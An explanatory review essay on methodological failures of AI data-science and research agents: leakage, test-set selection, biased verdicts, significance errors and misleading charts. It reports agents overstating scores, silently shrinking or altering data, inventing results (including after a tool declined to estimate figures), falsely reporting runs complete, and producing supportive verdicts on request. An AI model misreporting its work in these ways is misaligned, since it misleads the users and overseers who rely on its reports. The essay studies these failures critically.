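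*LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data*, published in November 2026, found agents making this mistake. Agents held out random periods in 28 runs, and in 26 of these the agent claimed a score more than 0.2 higher than its model later got. Across seven of the study's conditions, Claude Sonnet held out random periods in 18 of its 35 runs, while Opus did so in five and Fable in none. Several Opus and Fable agents noticed the overlap and kept neighbouring periods apart.

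Fable cost 15 times as much per run as Sonnet, but clear instructions also helped. When the prompt included instructions to keep each period together and leave a gap between training and validation data, no claimed score exceeded the real one by more than 0.049. Whoever wrote that prompt had to know that the gap was necessary.

A clean test can still give the wrong impression if it covers an unusual period. On the same study's practice leaderboard, 96% of valid runs scored below zero, yet 98% scored above zero in all four scoring rounds. Anyone who relied on the practice scores would have thrown away models that worked.

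The right way to divide the data depends on how people will use the model. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems*, describe a competition to predict whether a Reddit comment breaks a given community rule. Because the model would have to handle new rules, an agent held out one rule at a time and trained the model on comments about the others. A random split would have measured how well the model handles new comments about familiar rules, which is an easier task. The competition's description stated that new rules would appear, but a company that asks for a model to predict which customers will cancel may not mention that it plans to use the model in a new country.

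### When the score becomes the goal

Even with clean data and a sound split, using the test data to choose between models inflates the score, as in Dwork and colleagues' demonstration. The error shrinks as the number of test cases grows. If 100 models guess at random between two equally common answers on 200 test cases, the best of them will be right about 59% of the time on average, by luck. On 20,000 cases, the best would average about 51%. In both cases, the winner's expected accuracy on fresh test data is 50%.

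Jin and colleagues explain that no test can show a predictive model is correct in the way a test can for ordinary code. An agent building such a model has to run it to estimate its quality, then revise it and run it again. Many systems create dozens of candidate solutions and develop those with the best scores.

An agent that keeps any change that raises a model's score will favour leaks, even if it doesn't intend to cheat. Handling missing values better might raise accuracy from 80% to 81%, while adding a leaking column, such as one recorded after the outcome, might raise it to 95%. In *LeakBench*, a simple procedure that kept adding whichever variable most improved the validation score chose leaking variables, and so did an automated machine learning program. Legitimate improvements are usually small, so an unusually large jump should prompt suspicion, but an agent told to maximise the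 score has reason to treat it as success.

SnipVote's *Agentic data science solutions often contain methodological failures* (2026), an AI-written summary of an October study, reports a pattern that fits this explanation. The study examined agents' solutions to 220 data science tasks. Most contained at least one methodological failure, such as leakage or improper validation, though such failures can be minor, so most of the scores were not necessarily badly wrong. Neither stronger models nor more elaborate agent designs eliminated these failures. Solutions with leakage tended to report higher accuracy. If this pattern holds, a user who asks several agents for a model and keeps the one with the highest reported accuracy is more likely to choose one with leakage.

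Other studies also find that poor validation is common, though they count different things. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) analysed 800 research runs by eight models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found that 69% of them used circular validation, meaning that they checked a result against something that had helped to produce it. *AdaPRA* (2026) lists unsound validation and leaked validation sets among the errors of data science agents, but the most common error it names is settling for the first solution that works, which leads to a poor score that is reported accurately.

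Agents have become much better at building predictive models, and leakage of this kind does not explain that progress. MLE-bench tests agents on 75 past competitions from the website Kaggle and scores them with answers they do not receive. The best system won a medal in 17% of the competitions in late 2024 and in more than 60% by early 2026, according to Jin and colleagues. Those scores may still be inflated, because an agent that searches the web can find the winning solutions to an old competition. New submissions to the benchmark's leaderboard are paused, partly because of such concerns.

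### Experiments with two AI scientist systems

Ordinary benchmarks make it hard to tell whether an agent solved a problem or remembered the answer. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) avoids this problem by using an invented task. Each case is a sequence of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule determines whether its label is "accept" or "reject". For example, the rule might be to accept a sequence only if it has exactly three triangles and its fourth symbol is red. The models could not have seen this task in their training data, and the researchers knew the right answers.

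They tested two AI scientist systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which use language models to carry out a research project from the first idea to a finished paper. Both ran on models that are well out of date, such as OpenAI's o3-mini. They looked for four failures: choosing easy datasets, leaking test data, reporting only favourable measures, and selecting experiments by their test results.

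**Choosing easy datasets.** Each system had to pick four of 20 datasets, which had meaningless names and were listed in random order. The prompt gave the best previous score on each dataset, which was higher for easier ones. Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list, regardless of difficulty, in 82.4% of the runs in which it made a choice. The AI Scientist v2 made 47.1% of its selections from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18.0% when the prompt left out the previous scores. Both systems chose before running any experiments, so they could not have picked datasets because their own methods had done well on them.

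**Leaking test data.** The researchers secretly reversed 20% or 30% of the answers in the test data. A model that had learned the rule perfectly would be right only 80% or 70% of the time, and a score well above that limit would suggest that the system had used the test answers. Neither system scored that high in any of its 20 runs. However, several Agent Laboratory runs scored about 50%, no better than guessing, and a modest leak could have raised such a score without taking it over the limit.

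The test did expose a different problem, in that both systems sometimes changed the data without saying so. The AI Scientist v2 exceeded the limit in five runs, scoring 100% in three of them. In all five it had used only part of the data or generated its own, and its papers did not always disclose this. Agent Laboratory did the same in two runs and disclosed it in neither. Its logs record a harmless reason, to make training or prototyping faster, but a reader would still have taken the scores as results on the original test data. *Beyond Execution* (Yu et al., 2026) describes similar behaviour in research agents, which silently shrink datasets or replace a failed component with one that looks up the answer.

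To test whether Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 would report only flattering results, the researchers defined two equally valid measures of accuracy in the prompt and altered the test data so that one looked worse than the other. Neither system consistently reported the better-looking measure. When the prompt listed the shape-based measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that one in all 20 runs, even when it was the less favourable. When the other measure came first, it reported both in 17 of 20 runs. The AI Scientist v2 reported neither requested measure in 16 of 40 runs, using alternatives such as training loss instead. These choices look arbitrary rather than dishonest, but a user who asked for a particular measure might still not get it.

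**Selecting experiments by test results.** Both systems run several experiments and use a reward function, an automatic judgement of quality, to decide which to take further. Luo and colleagues gave sets of five completed experiments, ranked from best to worst, to each system's reward function. In one version, the experiment with the best training and validation results also had the best test result. In the other, they reversed the test results and left everything else unchanged. A system that ignored test results would make the same choices in both versions.

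| Experiment chosen | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, original | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst in training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Each column covers 200 trials, and the remaining choices went to the three experiments in between. Test results clearly influenced both systems, especially The AI Scientist v2. The reversed version is artificial, and a careful person might also hesitate over an experiment that did well in validation and badly on the test, but they would look for a bug rather than promote the experiment with the best test score. With 10,000 test cases, as here, choosing the luckiest of five equally good models would inflate the test score by only about half a percentage point on average. The inflation grows when a system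 tries hundreds of candidates on a few hundred cases.

The developers of the two systems created this problem by having the reward function evaluate test results, so a user may not be able to fix it with more careful prompts. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) uses a safer design, adopted after a pilot study exposed shortcuts. The agent that improves the model has no access to the test data, and a separate agent calculates the score with standard code. This stops the first agent from choosing models by their test scores or writing its own scoring code. The design would not catch the late diagnoses in the hospital example, because the test data would contain them too.

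## From estimates to conclusions: how correct numbers become wrong claims

Even when an analysis avoids every error described so far, the agent still has to turn the numbers into a statement that somebody can act on. An **estimate** is a number the analysis produces, such as a regression coefficient with its confidence interval. A **verdict** is a statement of whether the evidence supports a hypothesis. A decision rule specifies which estimates would count as support.

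Suppose an agent estimates how immigration affects public support for six social policies. Five of the six estimates are negative, as the hypothesis predicts, but only two are statistically significant. The agent would report the hypothesis as "not supported" if its rule requires four significant negative estimates, but as "supported" if the rule requires only one, or only that most estimates be negative. A user who reads only the conclusion cannot tell which rule the agent applied, or whether it chose the rule after seeing the results.

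### The same estimates, a different verdict

Alizadeh and colleagues measured how far estimates and verdicts can diverge. In their main experiment, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5 each tested Breznau and colleagues' hypothesis that immigration reduces support for social policy in 20 separate runs, using the same survey data. In every run, the agent had to write a research plan without analysing the data, then carry out the plan and choose one of three verdicts: support, lack of support, or not testable. The researchers mentioned in the instructions that an earlier study had found no general effect.

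The table compares the agents' results with those of 20 teams drawn at random from Breznau and colleagues' 73.

| | Human teams | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total estimates | 342 | 1,058 | 359 |
| Fewest and most in one team or run | 1 and 54 | 14 and 107 | 2 and 58 |
| Significantly negative | 22% | 19% | 23% |
| Not significant | 59% | 77% | 61% |
| Significantly positive | 19% | 4% | 16% |

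Claude Code fitted about three times as many models as Codex or the human teams. Its models varied about as much as the human ones, while Codex's varied less. Neither agent simply copied human practice. Claude Code's main model usually included both the number of immigrants in a country and the rate of new arrivals, a combination that none of the 342 human models used in this way. The agents showed more variety here than in the finance studies, although part of it consists of robustness checks within a single run.

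With neutral instructions, Claude Code concluded that the data supported the hypothesis in 2 of 20 runs, and Codex in 3. Alizadeh and colleagues then told each agent that it was a social scientist who believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies and who favoured tougher immigration laws. Both agents changed some of their methods, but their average estimates moved only from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations. The number of runs in which the agent found support for the hypothesis rose from 2 to 5 for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 for Codex, which could easily be chance.

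Assigned beliefs did shift agents' estimates in Miao and colleagues' experiment, probably in part because those agents searched step by step instead of planning first. The two experiments also used different models.

A third version of the task had a much larger effect because its prompt explicitly told the agents to explore defensible alternatives and "select the results that most closely align with the hypothesis".

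| | Claude Code, neutral | Claude Code, told to seek support | Codex, neutral | Codex, told to seek support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly negative estimates | 19% | 26% | 23% | 25% |
| Runs with a verdict of support | 2 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

The share of Claude Code's verdicts expressing support rose from 10% to 90%, while its estimates shifted by no more than chance could explain. Anyone who checked only the coefficients would have thought the instruction had almost no effect.

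An agent can reach a supportive verdict from unsupportive estimates by softening its decision rule, for example by accepting p-values below 0.10 instead of 0.05. It can also omit the rule and argue from whichever estimates look favourable. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute Claude Code's change mainly to omission. They found softening in only three of the 20 runs. In one of those, the agent adopted a new rule after noticing that 16 of its 18 main estimates pointed in the supportive direction. The number of plans without a rule rose from 9 to 12, and at least 10 of those 12 runs ended in a supportive verdict.

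Missing rules cannot be the whole explanation, however. Eight plans still contained a rule, and judging from the totals, at least six of those runs must also have reached a verdict of support. With neutral instructions, none of the 11 runs with a rule did. The drop in the number of conclusions that quoted a rule from the plan, from 10 to 2, is more revealing. Some of the remaining rules may also have been easier to satisfy, but a rule in the plan offers little protection if the agent ignores it when writing the conclusion.

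Codex behaved differently. None of its plans had a section stating a decision rule when the prompt was neutral, but three did when the prompt asked for support for the hypothesis. With that prompt, it also more often used rules that count the hypothesis as supported if either the number of immigrants or the rate of arrivals has a significant negative effect. It never lowered its significance threshold. Its share of significantly positive estimates fell from 16% to 5%, which Alizadeh and colleagues take as a sign that the instruction did not steer its choice of models. But positive estimates count against the hypothesis, so the instruction would favour such a drop, and Codex may have been somewhat affected.

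The experiment covered only one question and two agents, and few users would ask for favourable results so bluntly. Breznau and colleagues' human teams never received a similar instruction, so it is unclear whether people would have resisted it better than the agents did.

### Misreading statistical significance

An agent can also reach a wrong verdict without any pressure from the user, by misinterpreting a significance test. One common mistake is to treat a statistically significant result as an important one. Suppose researchers randomly give half of 100,000 pupils a tutoring app, and those pupils score an average of 0.3 points higher on a 100-point test. If scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the p-value is about 0.002. An agent could correctly report a "significant improvement", but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.1 to 0.5 points, so the benefit is probably too small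 for a school to care about. As *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) points out, a very small difference can be statistically significant in a large sample.

The opposite mistake is to treat a non-significant result as proof that there is no effect. Suppose that 12 of 100 patients die on a new drug and 18 of 100 on the old one. The p-value is about 0.23, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 16 fewer deaths per 100 patients to 4 more. The trial is too small to distinguish a drug that saves many lives from one that does some harm, yet a report might conclude from the p-value that the new drug "does not reduce deaths".

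A non-significant result can be good evidence against a large effect if the estimate is precise enough. If 15.0% of 10,000 patients die on one drug and 15.1% of 10,000 on the other, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly one death fewer per 100 patients to one more. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) recommends comparing the interval with the smallest difference that would matter to patients, fixed in advance. If that difference is two deaths per 100, this trial rules it out, but a much smaller trial with similar death rates might not, because its interval would be wider. Somebody who knows the disease has to set this threshold, because it can't be calculated from the trial data.

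Alizadeh and colleagues' "lack of support" verdict also does not distinguish good evidence that immigration has little effect from evidence too weak to settle the matter.

Researchers often make this mistake themselves. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) cites an earlier study of 137 statements about non-significant results in the abstracts of three leading psychology journals. In 23% of them, the authors inferred that the effect did not exist in the population, and in 48% they wrote that there was no difference in the sample. In 18%, they correctly reported only that the result was not significant.

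Language models learn from text of this kind. *Artificial intelligence and dichotomania* (McShane, Gal and Duhachek, 2025) found that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude also divided results too sharply into significant and non-significant. Today's best models are far ahead of those available then and may do better.

Agents occasionally interpret a high p-value as evidence of an effect. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) describes a test with no real effect to find. The agent calculated p-values of 0.78 and 0.87, which are no evidence of an effect. It then had to answer the research question on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes), and it chose 80, citing "statistical significance" as one reason.

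### Taking an association for a cause

Suppose a company finds that 5% of customers who attended its webinar later cancelled, compared with 13% of those who did not. An agent might report that webinars "reduce cancellations by eight percentage points". But suppose also that 900 of the 1,000 customers who attended were frequent users, compared with 900 of the 9,000 who did not. If 4% of frequent users and 14% of occasional users cancel whether or not they attend, the overall rates will be exactly 5% and 13%. Attendance could still help the company predict who will cancel, but sending everyone to the webinar would not reduce cancellations.

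Today's agents understand this distinction well when a question draws attention to it, but have more trouble working out for themselves what causes what. Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *ACED*, tested both abilities in October on simulated systems whose causes they knew. One set of questions named the comparison to make, and the agent could request data or run experiments before answering. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got all 50 questions right and Claude Opus 5.5 98%.

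In the harder task, the output of a system such as a greenhouse had fallen, and the agent had 15 experiments to find out why and recommend a repair. It could choose from about 25 controls, and the simulations included misleading correlations. To pass, the agent had to achieve at least 90% of the improvement from the best known repair and explain the causes mostly correctly. GPT-6 Astra passed in 43% of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Opus 5.5 in 17%. GPT-6 Astra had answered only 62% of the simpler questions correctly, so doing well at one task did not guarantee doing well at the other.

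Mistaking correlation for cause accounts for only some of these failures. The strongest models often tested the right control but missed the right dose or combination, and they almost never repaired systems with two independent causes. Chen and colleagues assigned the controls' effects at random, so ordinary knowledge of greenhouses or hospitals was unreliable. In that respect, the task was harder than many real ones, but it was easier in that the agents could run experiments, which an agent given a finished data file usually cannot do.

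### Kidney stones and Simpson's paradox

The same data can support opposite conclusions, depending on whether the analyst divides the cases into groups. In **Simpson's paradox**, an association found in a whole population disappears or reverses within its subgroups. Bonovas and Piovani (2023), in *Simpson's Paradox in Clinical Research*, trace the observation to 1899, although the name comes from a paper Simpson published in 1951.

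A well-known example comes from *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi* (1986), a study of kidney stone treatments. Treatment A was open surgery, and treatment B was a less invasive operation that removes the stone through a small puncture. A treatment counted as successful if the stone was gone or smaller than 2 mm after three months.

| Stones | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
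| Large | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Treatment A did better with small stones and with large ones, yet treatment B did better overall. This happens because each overall rate is an average weighted by the treatment's own mix of patients:

- Treatment A: 0.25 × 93% + 0.75 × 73% = 78%
- Treatment B: 0.77 × 87% + 0.23 × 69% = 83%

Three-quarters of the patients given treatment A had large stones, which are harder to treat, compared with less than a quarter of those given treatment B. Stone size also affected the overall results more than the choice of treatment did. *Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither* notes that doctors succeeded with 88% of small stones and 72% of large ones, a gap of 16 percentage points, while the overall gap between treatments was 5 points.

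*Causal Confirmation Measures* makes the comparison fair by calculating both treatments' success rates for the same mix of patients. Of all 700 patients, 51% had small stones and 49% had large ones. With that mix, treatment A would succeed in about 83% of cases and treatment B in about 78%, which reverses the original result.

Whether this adjustment is right depends on how patients came to receive each treatment, which the table does not show. According to *Causal inference methods for systematic reviews*, doctors tended to give the newer, less invasive treatment to patients with smaller stones. Stone size is a confounder because it affected both the choice of treatment and the chance of success. Comparing patients with similar stones removes this distortion, so the results within each group are the better guide.

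The same numbers would support the opposite conclusion if they had come from a different study. Suppose that A and B are drugs, that researchers assigned patients to them at random, and that the rows show whether a patient's blood pressure was low or high *after* treatment. Drug B brought 270 of 350 patients into the low group, and drug A only 87. If low blood pressure helps patients recover, this is part of how drug B works. Comparing only patients with the same blood pressure would remove that benefit and make drug A look better. The overall rates correctly show that drug B is the better choice. *Causal inference methods for systematic reviews* uses the term "overadjustment" for the mistake of controlling for the wrong variable.

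An agent that always trusted the subgroup results would therefore be right about the kidney stones and wrong about the drugs. It could still do well on a benchmark such as *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (2025), which includes datasets where a drug appears to help overall but harms every age group. A drug cannot change a patient's age, so splitting by age is sensible in those cases. An agent may also recognise the kidney stone table from its training data.

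Knowing about stone size may not be enough either. Doctors may have preferred one operation for frail patients. *Confounding* also notes that the study covers treatments from 1972 to 1985, and if most of the newer operations took place late in that period, general improvements in care could have favoured them. The sample is also small, with p-values of about 0.13 for the overall difference and 0.11 after adjustment for stone size, so a report that declared treatment A superior would overstate the evidence.

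### Results that the code never produced

The mistakes described so far all start from numbers the agent calculated. Agents also report results that their code never produced, or that it produced for something else.

For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked nine agents to write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers. GPT-6 Astra then compared each of the 135 resulting papers with the agent's code and logs, and 114 failed the check. In 85 papers, reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 reported work that the agent had not done. A paper failed if any one item did, so many of the papers that failed may have been mostly accurate.

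Some newer models did much better. Eleven of GPT-6 Astra's 15 papers passed, and none of the 15 contained numbers that contradicted the evidence. Six of GPT-5.6 Sol's papers passed and four of Claude Opus 5.5's, but none from the other six agents did. GPT-6 Astra graded the papers, including its own, but Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of them, and OpenAI's agents still did better. Opus 5.5 was more lenient, passing 12 of the 30 papers, while GPT-6 Astra had passed six.

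A faulty check can lead an agent to claim falsely that its work is complete. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, Claude Fable 5 planned a series of experiments but left four of them out of the program that launched the runs. It then used that program's list to check whether everything had finished, so the check showed 41 of 41 runs complete even though the four missing experiments had never started.

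Unsupported numbers can seem like inventions, but most of those that Alfaqeeh and colleagues found came from the wrong place in the agent's own files. They checked 211 numerical results by hand and found 53 that the evidence did not support. Of these, 47 appeared in the files as a different quantity, and only six did not appear at all. For example:

- A paper gave a score of 0.9992 for its new method, but this was the score of the method it was meant to improve on.
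- A reported error of 0.045 was actually a standard deviation from another experiment.
- A figure of 1.57, presented as a multiplier for the cost of a computation, matched only a line recording that a step had taken 1.57 seconds.

Even the six missing numbers may have been real results that the agent calculated but did not save. The 53 errors do not give an error rate for agents' papers in general, because the researchers deliberately included a large share of claims that an automatic checker had already traced to a source. But searching an agent's files for a reported number is not enough, because in this sample such a search would have missed 87% to 95% of the unsupported claims.

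Agents sometimes invent data. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* describes an agent running MiniMax M3 that was conducting a meta-analysis, which combines the results of earlier studies. The agent needed average weight gains from a published experiment, but the tables were images that its web tool could not read. The tool returned a message that it could not make up or estimate the figures. The agent then filled in the missing averages from assumed baselines and fragments of text. It reported effect sizes with confidence intervals and p-values, including a harmful effect that was "significant" at p = 0.047. The formulas may have been correct, but the confidence interval for that effect reflected none of the uncertainty about the invented inputs. Such cases were rare in the paper, and this agent did describe the step as a "reconstruction".

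An AI agent asked for more evidence may invent it. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes a system in which one agent wrote papers and another reviewed them. When the reviewer asked for more ablation studies, which remove parts of a method to see how much each contributes, the writing agent often made up the results, and the paper's review score improved. Telling the agent not to invent data did not reliably prevent this unless it also received enough real experimental results.

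Checking results against the records worked better in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), which followed agents through two research projects. A main agent delegated tasks to other agents, which invented or misrepresented results five times. The main agent had instructions to double-check their work, and it caught all five errors before the final draft.

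## Charts that mislead when nobody checks them

An agent can chart accurate numbers in a way that misleads readers, and it may never see the chart. Its plotting code saves an image file, but the agent often gets back only text, such as the file's name or an error message. Unless the agent opens the image, it cannot see that one line covers another or that the labels are unreadable. Rahman and colleagues found that most data science agents in 2025 ran their code but had few ways to revise their work based on the output.

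Some systems return charts to the agent as images. *DSAEval* (2026) tested three models on four kinds of data science task, with and without the images. Average scores were 2% to 11% higher with images in all 12 comparisons, but 10 of the 12 confidence intervals reached zero after rounding, so the benefit may be small. The models (Qwen3-VL-30B, GPT-5-nano and Grok-4.1-fast) were also far weaker than today's best.

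### Choices that change the picture

To make a chart, an agent has to decide which rows to combine, what type of chart to use, where the axes start and end, whether to smooth the data, how to show uncertainty, and what to write in the title and caption. The code can run without error whatever the agent decides.

Suleymanli, Lageweg and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs ready to help non-expert users to make charts*, asked language models to plot the regional distribution of newborn boys and girls in the Caribbean Netherlands. The code ran in all four of the results they show, but only OpenAI's o1 drew the right chart, with separate bars for boys and girls in each region. Claude 3.5 averaged all the regions together. A GPT-4 model grouped the births by year instead of region and joined them with a line. Llama 3.1 also grouped them by year, and it drew the two sets of bars on top of each other,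 which hid the boys' bar whenever it was shorter. These models are long out of date, but a user of any model still has to check that the chart answers the question.

Aggregated data can also mislead when they are grouped correctly. Suppose a shop receives 30 orders a day and its data end on 10 June. A chart of monthly totals would show about 900 orders in each earlier month and 300 in June, which would look like a collapse in sales.

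Smoothing can hide a sharp drop. If monthly sales fall from 100 to 60 and stay there, a 12-month moving average falls only to 96.7 in the first month, because eleven of its twelve values are still 100. The chart shows a dip of about 3% when sales have fallen by 40%. One of the better charts in Suleymanli and colleagues' study avoided this problem by drawing the monthly values as thin lines behind the moving average.

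Error bars are ambiguous unless the caption says what they represent. If 100 customers give satisfaction scores with a standard deviation of 10, the bars could extend 10 points either side of the average (the standard deviation), 1 point (the standard error) or about 2 points (a 95% confidence interval). The shortest bars make the result look most certain, although all three come from the same data.

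Finally, a chart's title can go beyond what the chart shows, for example by giving a reason for the pattern. Agents can explain meaningless patterns, as Claude did when it charted Kucharski's random data.

### Where the axis starts

Suppose average customer satisfaction rose from 50 to 52 on a 100-point scale, and an agent draws the two averages as bars on an axis that starts at 48. The bars are 2 and 4 units high, so the second is twice as tall as the first, although the score rose by only 4%.

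Edward Tufte, who wrote an influential book on statistical graphics, proposed a measure of this distortion called the **lie factor**:

lie factor = size of the change shown in the chart ÷ size of the change in the data

Here it is 100% ÷ 4% = 25. An accurate chart has a lie factor of 1. For these two bars, the formula simplifies to 50 ÷ (50 − *s*), where *s* is the value at which the axis starts, so the distortion grows quickly as the start of the axis approaches the smaller value:

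| Axis starts at | Bar heights | Apparent increase | Lie factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 and 52 | 4% | 1 |
| 40 | 10 and 12 | 20% | 5 |
| 48 | 2 and 4 | 100% | 25 |
| 49 | 1 and 3 | 200% | 50 |

Bars should start at zero because readers compare their lengths. Readers judge the line in a line chart more by its position and slope, so an axis that starts above zero may be the better choice. For example, a patient's temperature rising from 37 °C to 39.5 °C, a serious fever, would look almost flat on an axis from 0 to 100 °C. The right range depends on how large a change matters in practice, which somebody has to know before drawing the chart.

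An axis can also end too early and hide the largest values from the reader, even though the code runs normally. *ChartJudgeBench* (2026), which examined how models recreate charts from images, describes this problem.

### What summary statistics hide

An agent can avoid misleading charts by reporting only numbers, but this creates a different problem, which the statistician Francis Anscombe illustrated in 1973 with four small invented datasets. The first three share the same *x* values.

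| *x* (sets 1–3) | *y*, set 1 | *y*, set 2 | *y*, set 3 | *x*, set 4 | *y*, set 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.26 | 3.10 | 5.39 | 8 | 5.25 |
| 5 | 5.68 | 4.74 | 5.73 | 8 | 5.56 |
| 6 | 7.24 | 6.13 | 6.08 | 8 | 5.76 |
| 7 | 4.82 | 7.26 | 6.42 | 8 | 6.58 |
| 8 | 6.95 | 8.14 | 6.77 | 8 | 6.89 |
| 9 | 8.81 | 8.77 | 7.11 | 8 | 7.04 |
| 10 | 8.04 | 9.14 | 7.46 | 8 | 7.71 |
| 11 | 8.33 | 9.26 | 7.81 | 8 | 7.91 |
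| 12 | 10.84 | 9.13 | 8.15 | 8 | 8.47 |
| 13 | 7.58 | 8.74 | 12.74 | 8 | 8.84 |
| 14 | 9.96 | 8.10 | 8.84 | 19 | 12.50 |

In all four sets, *x* has a mean of 9 and a variance of 11, and *y* has a mean of 7.50 and a variance of about 4.12. The correlation is about 0.816, and the best-fitting line is close to *y* = 3 + 0.5*x*, with a p-value of about 0.002. An agent that printed only these statistics would have reason to draw the same conclusion about each set.

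Scatterplots would show that the line is a sensible summary of set 1 only:

- **Set 2** is a smooth curve that peaks at about *x* = 11 and then falls. At *x* = 20 the line predicts 13, while the curve predicts about −1.
- **Set 3** is an almost perfect straight line with one stray point, at *x* = 13. Without that point, the slope is about 0.35 instead of 0.5.
- **Set 4** has ten points at *x* = 8 and one at *x* = 19. Without the last point there would be no slope to estimate, so the whole relationship depends on a single observation.

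Each chart has to show the individual points, because the four charts would look almost identical if an agent drew only the fitted line. Somebody also has to decide what to do about the outlier in set 3, which could be a typing error or the most important case in the data.

### How often generated charts are wrong

Agents now nearly always produce a chart when asked, but the chart often differs from what an expert would have drawn. The most recent evidence is *VisCodeBench* (Nguyen, Elton and colleagues, November 2026), which collected 2,672 chart requests based on coursework, scientific papers and the website Our World in Data. Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5 completed every task, though both models have since been superseded.

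The researchers compared the data points in each chart with those in a reference chart, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Claude Code averaged 0.81 on the scientific charts, the best result in the study. No system scored above 0.70 on the coursework or 0.69 on the Our World in Data charts. Yet a language model gave Claude Code at least 4.76 out of 5 for readability on all three sets, so a chart that is easy to read may still show the wrong data.

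Preparing the data seems to cause more trouble than drawing the chart. Claude Code scored 0.86 on scientific charts whose data were ready to plot, but 0.73 when the data first needed reshaping or other processing.

The score of 0.81 comes from comparing each chart with one reference, so an agent loses points if it groups the data in a different but equally sensible way. The score therefore does not mean that 19% of the charts were wrong. It also does not show whether a mismatch would mislead anyone, and a chart could match the reference data perfectly but still have a badly chosen axis.

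*DEEPCHART* (Tang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examines where the errors enter. Models had to find numbers in long documents, calculate the quantities to plot, and draw the chart. The researchers scored the numbers using F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model leaves out expected values or adds others. When given the experimental data from scientific papers, eight models averaged 0.69 for finding the right values but only 0.24 for the quantities they calculated from them.

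These errors were often not visible in the finished charts, so a reviewer who looked only at the charts could miss them. In tasks based on market reports, Gemini 3 Pro's code produced a chart 98% of the time, and its charts met 74% of the visual requirements, as judged by another model. But its F1 score for the calculated quantities was only 0.45. The low F1 score may overstate how many numbers were wrong, because models also lost points for listing values that the reference solution did not use. The task was also harder than charting a tidy data file, since the reports averaged 218 pages and the models received them as images.

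Correcting a chart can introduce new errors. *RealChart2Code* (2026), which tested models on recreating and editing charts, found that they often made the requested change but broke a part that had been correct. It also found that models plotted some data series against the wrong axis. After asking an agent to fix a legend, a user should check the whole chart again.

Letting agents inspect their own charts looks promising, but it is unclear how much it helps. Suleymanli and colleagues scored charts of Dutch official statistics with 22 yes-or-no questions. The best model that wrote its code in one attempt, o1, scored 7.4 out of 10 for handling the data and 7.5 for visual quality. Claude 3.7, which could look at its charts and revise them, scored 9.4 and 8.9. But Claude 3.7 could also open the data files, while o1 was given only a description, the column names and a sample row. The researchers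 did not report results for Claude 3.7 without these advantages.

### Can models detect misleading charts?

If models could reliably recognise misleading charts, an agent could check its own work or another agent's. Lo and Qu (2024) were among the first to test this, in *How Good (Or Bad) Are LLMs at Detecting Misleading Visualizations?* They used four early models that could read images, including versions of ChatGPT and Gemini. The models became less accurate as the prompt listed more types of fault to look for.

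*Is this chart lying to me?* (Tonglet, Zimny and colleagues, 2025) introduces a much larger test called Misviz, with 2,604 real charts, about 69% of them misleading. It covers 12 faults, including axes that don't start at zero, 3D effects, dates out of order, and bars whose sizes don't match their labels. GPT-4.1 correctly classified 84% of the charts as misleading or not, and o3 did almost as well. Both models were worse at naming the faults. The better of the two at this, o3, listed exactly the right ones for 59% of the misleading charts.

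The 84% figure makes GPT-4.1 look more reliable than it would be in practice. The model caught 94% of the misleading charts, but its other scores imply that it also flagged about 38% of the sound ones. If only 100 of 1,000 charts were misleading, it would flag 94 of them and about 345 of the 900 sound charts, so only about one warning in five would be right. A user who received that many false alarms might soon ignore every warning.

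A program with fixed rules gave far fewer false warnings. On artificial charts for which it had the exact axis values, 99.7% of its warnings were correct. It caught 52% of the misleading charts, partly because its rules covered only six of the 12 faults. This approach suits charts made by agents, because the axis values are available from the plotting code.

Newer models read charts better than most people but still judge them poorly. In *LLMs have Visualization Literacy*, Seto, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash to answer 53 questions about ordinary charts, such as which value was highest. GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash each did better than the general public on 47 questions, and Claude did better on 40. Claude's score was probably too low, because the marking program rejected some correct answers that came with explanations.

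The researchers then asked the models to list the faults in 2,855 misleading charts and in 285 charts that the researchers had corrected. All three models often named the wrong faults. On the corrected charts, Claude reported an average of 0.9 faults per chart, GPT 1.5 and Gemini 2.2. Some of these complaints may have been reasonable, since the most common was that something was too small, which is a matter of opinion. But the researchers had told the models to return an empty list if they found nothing misleading, and the models often listed faults anyway.

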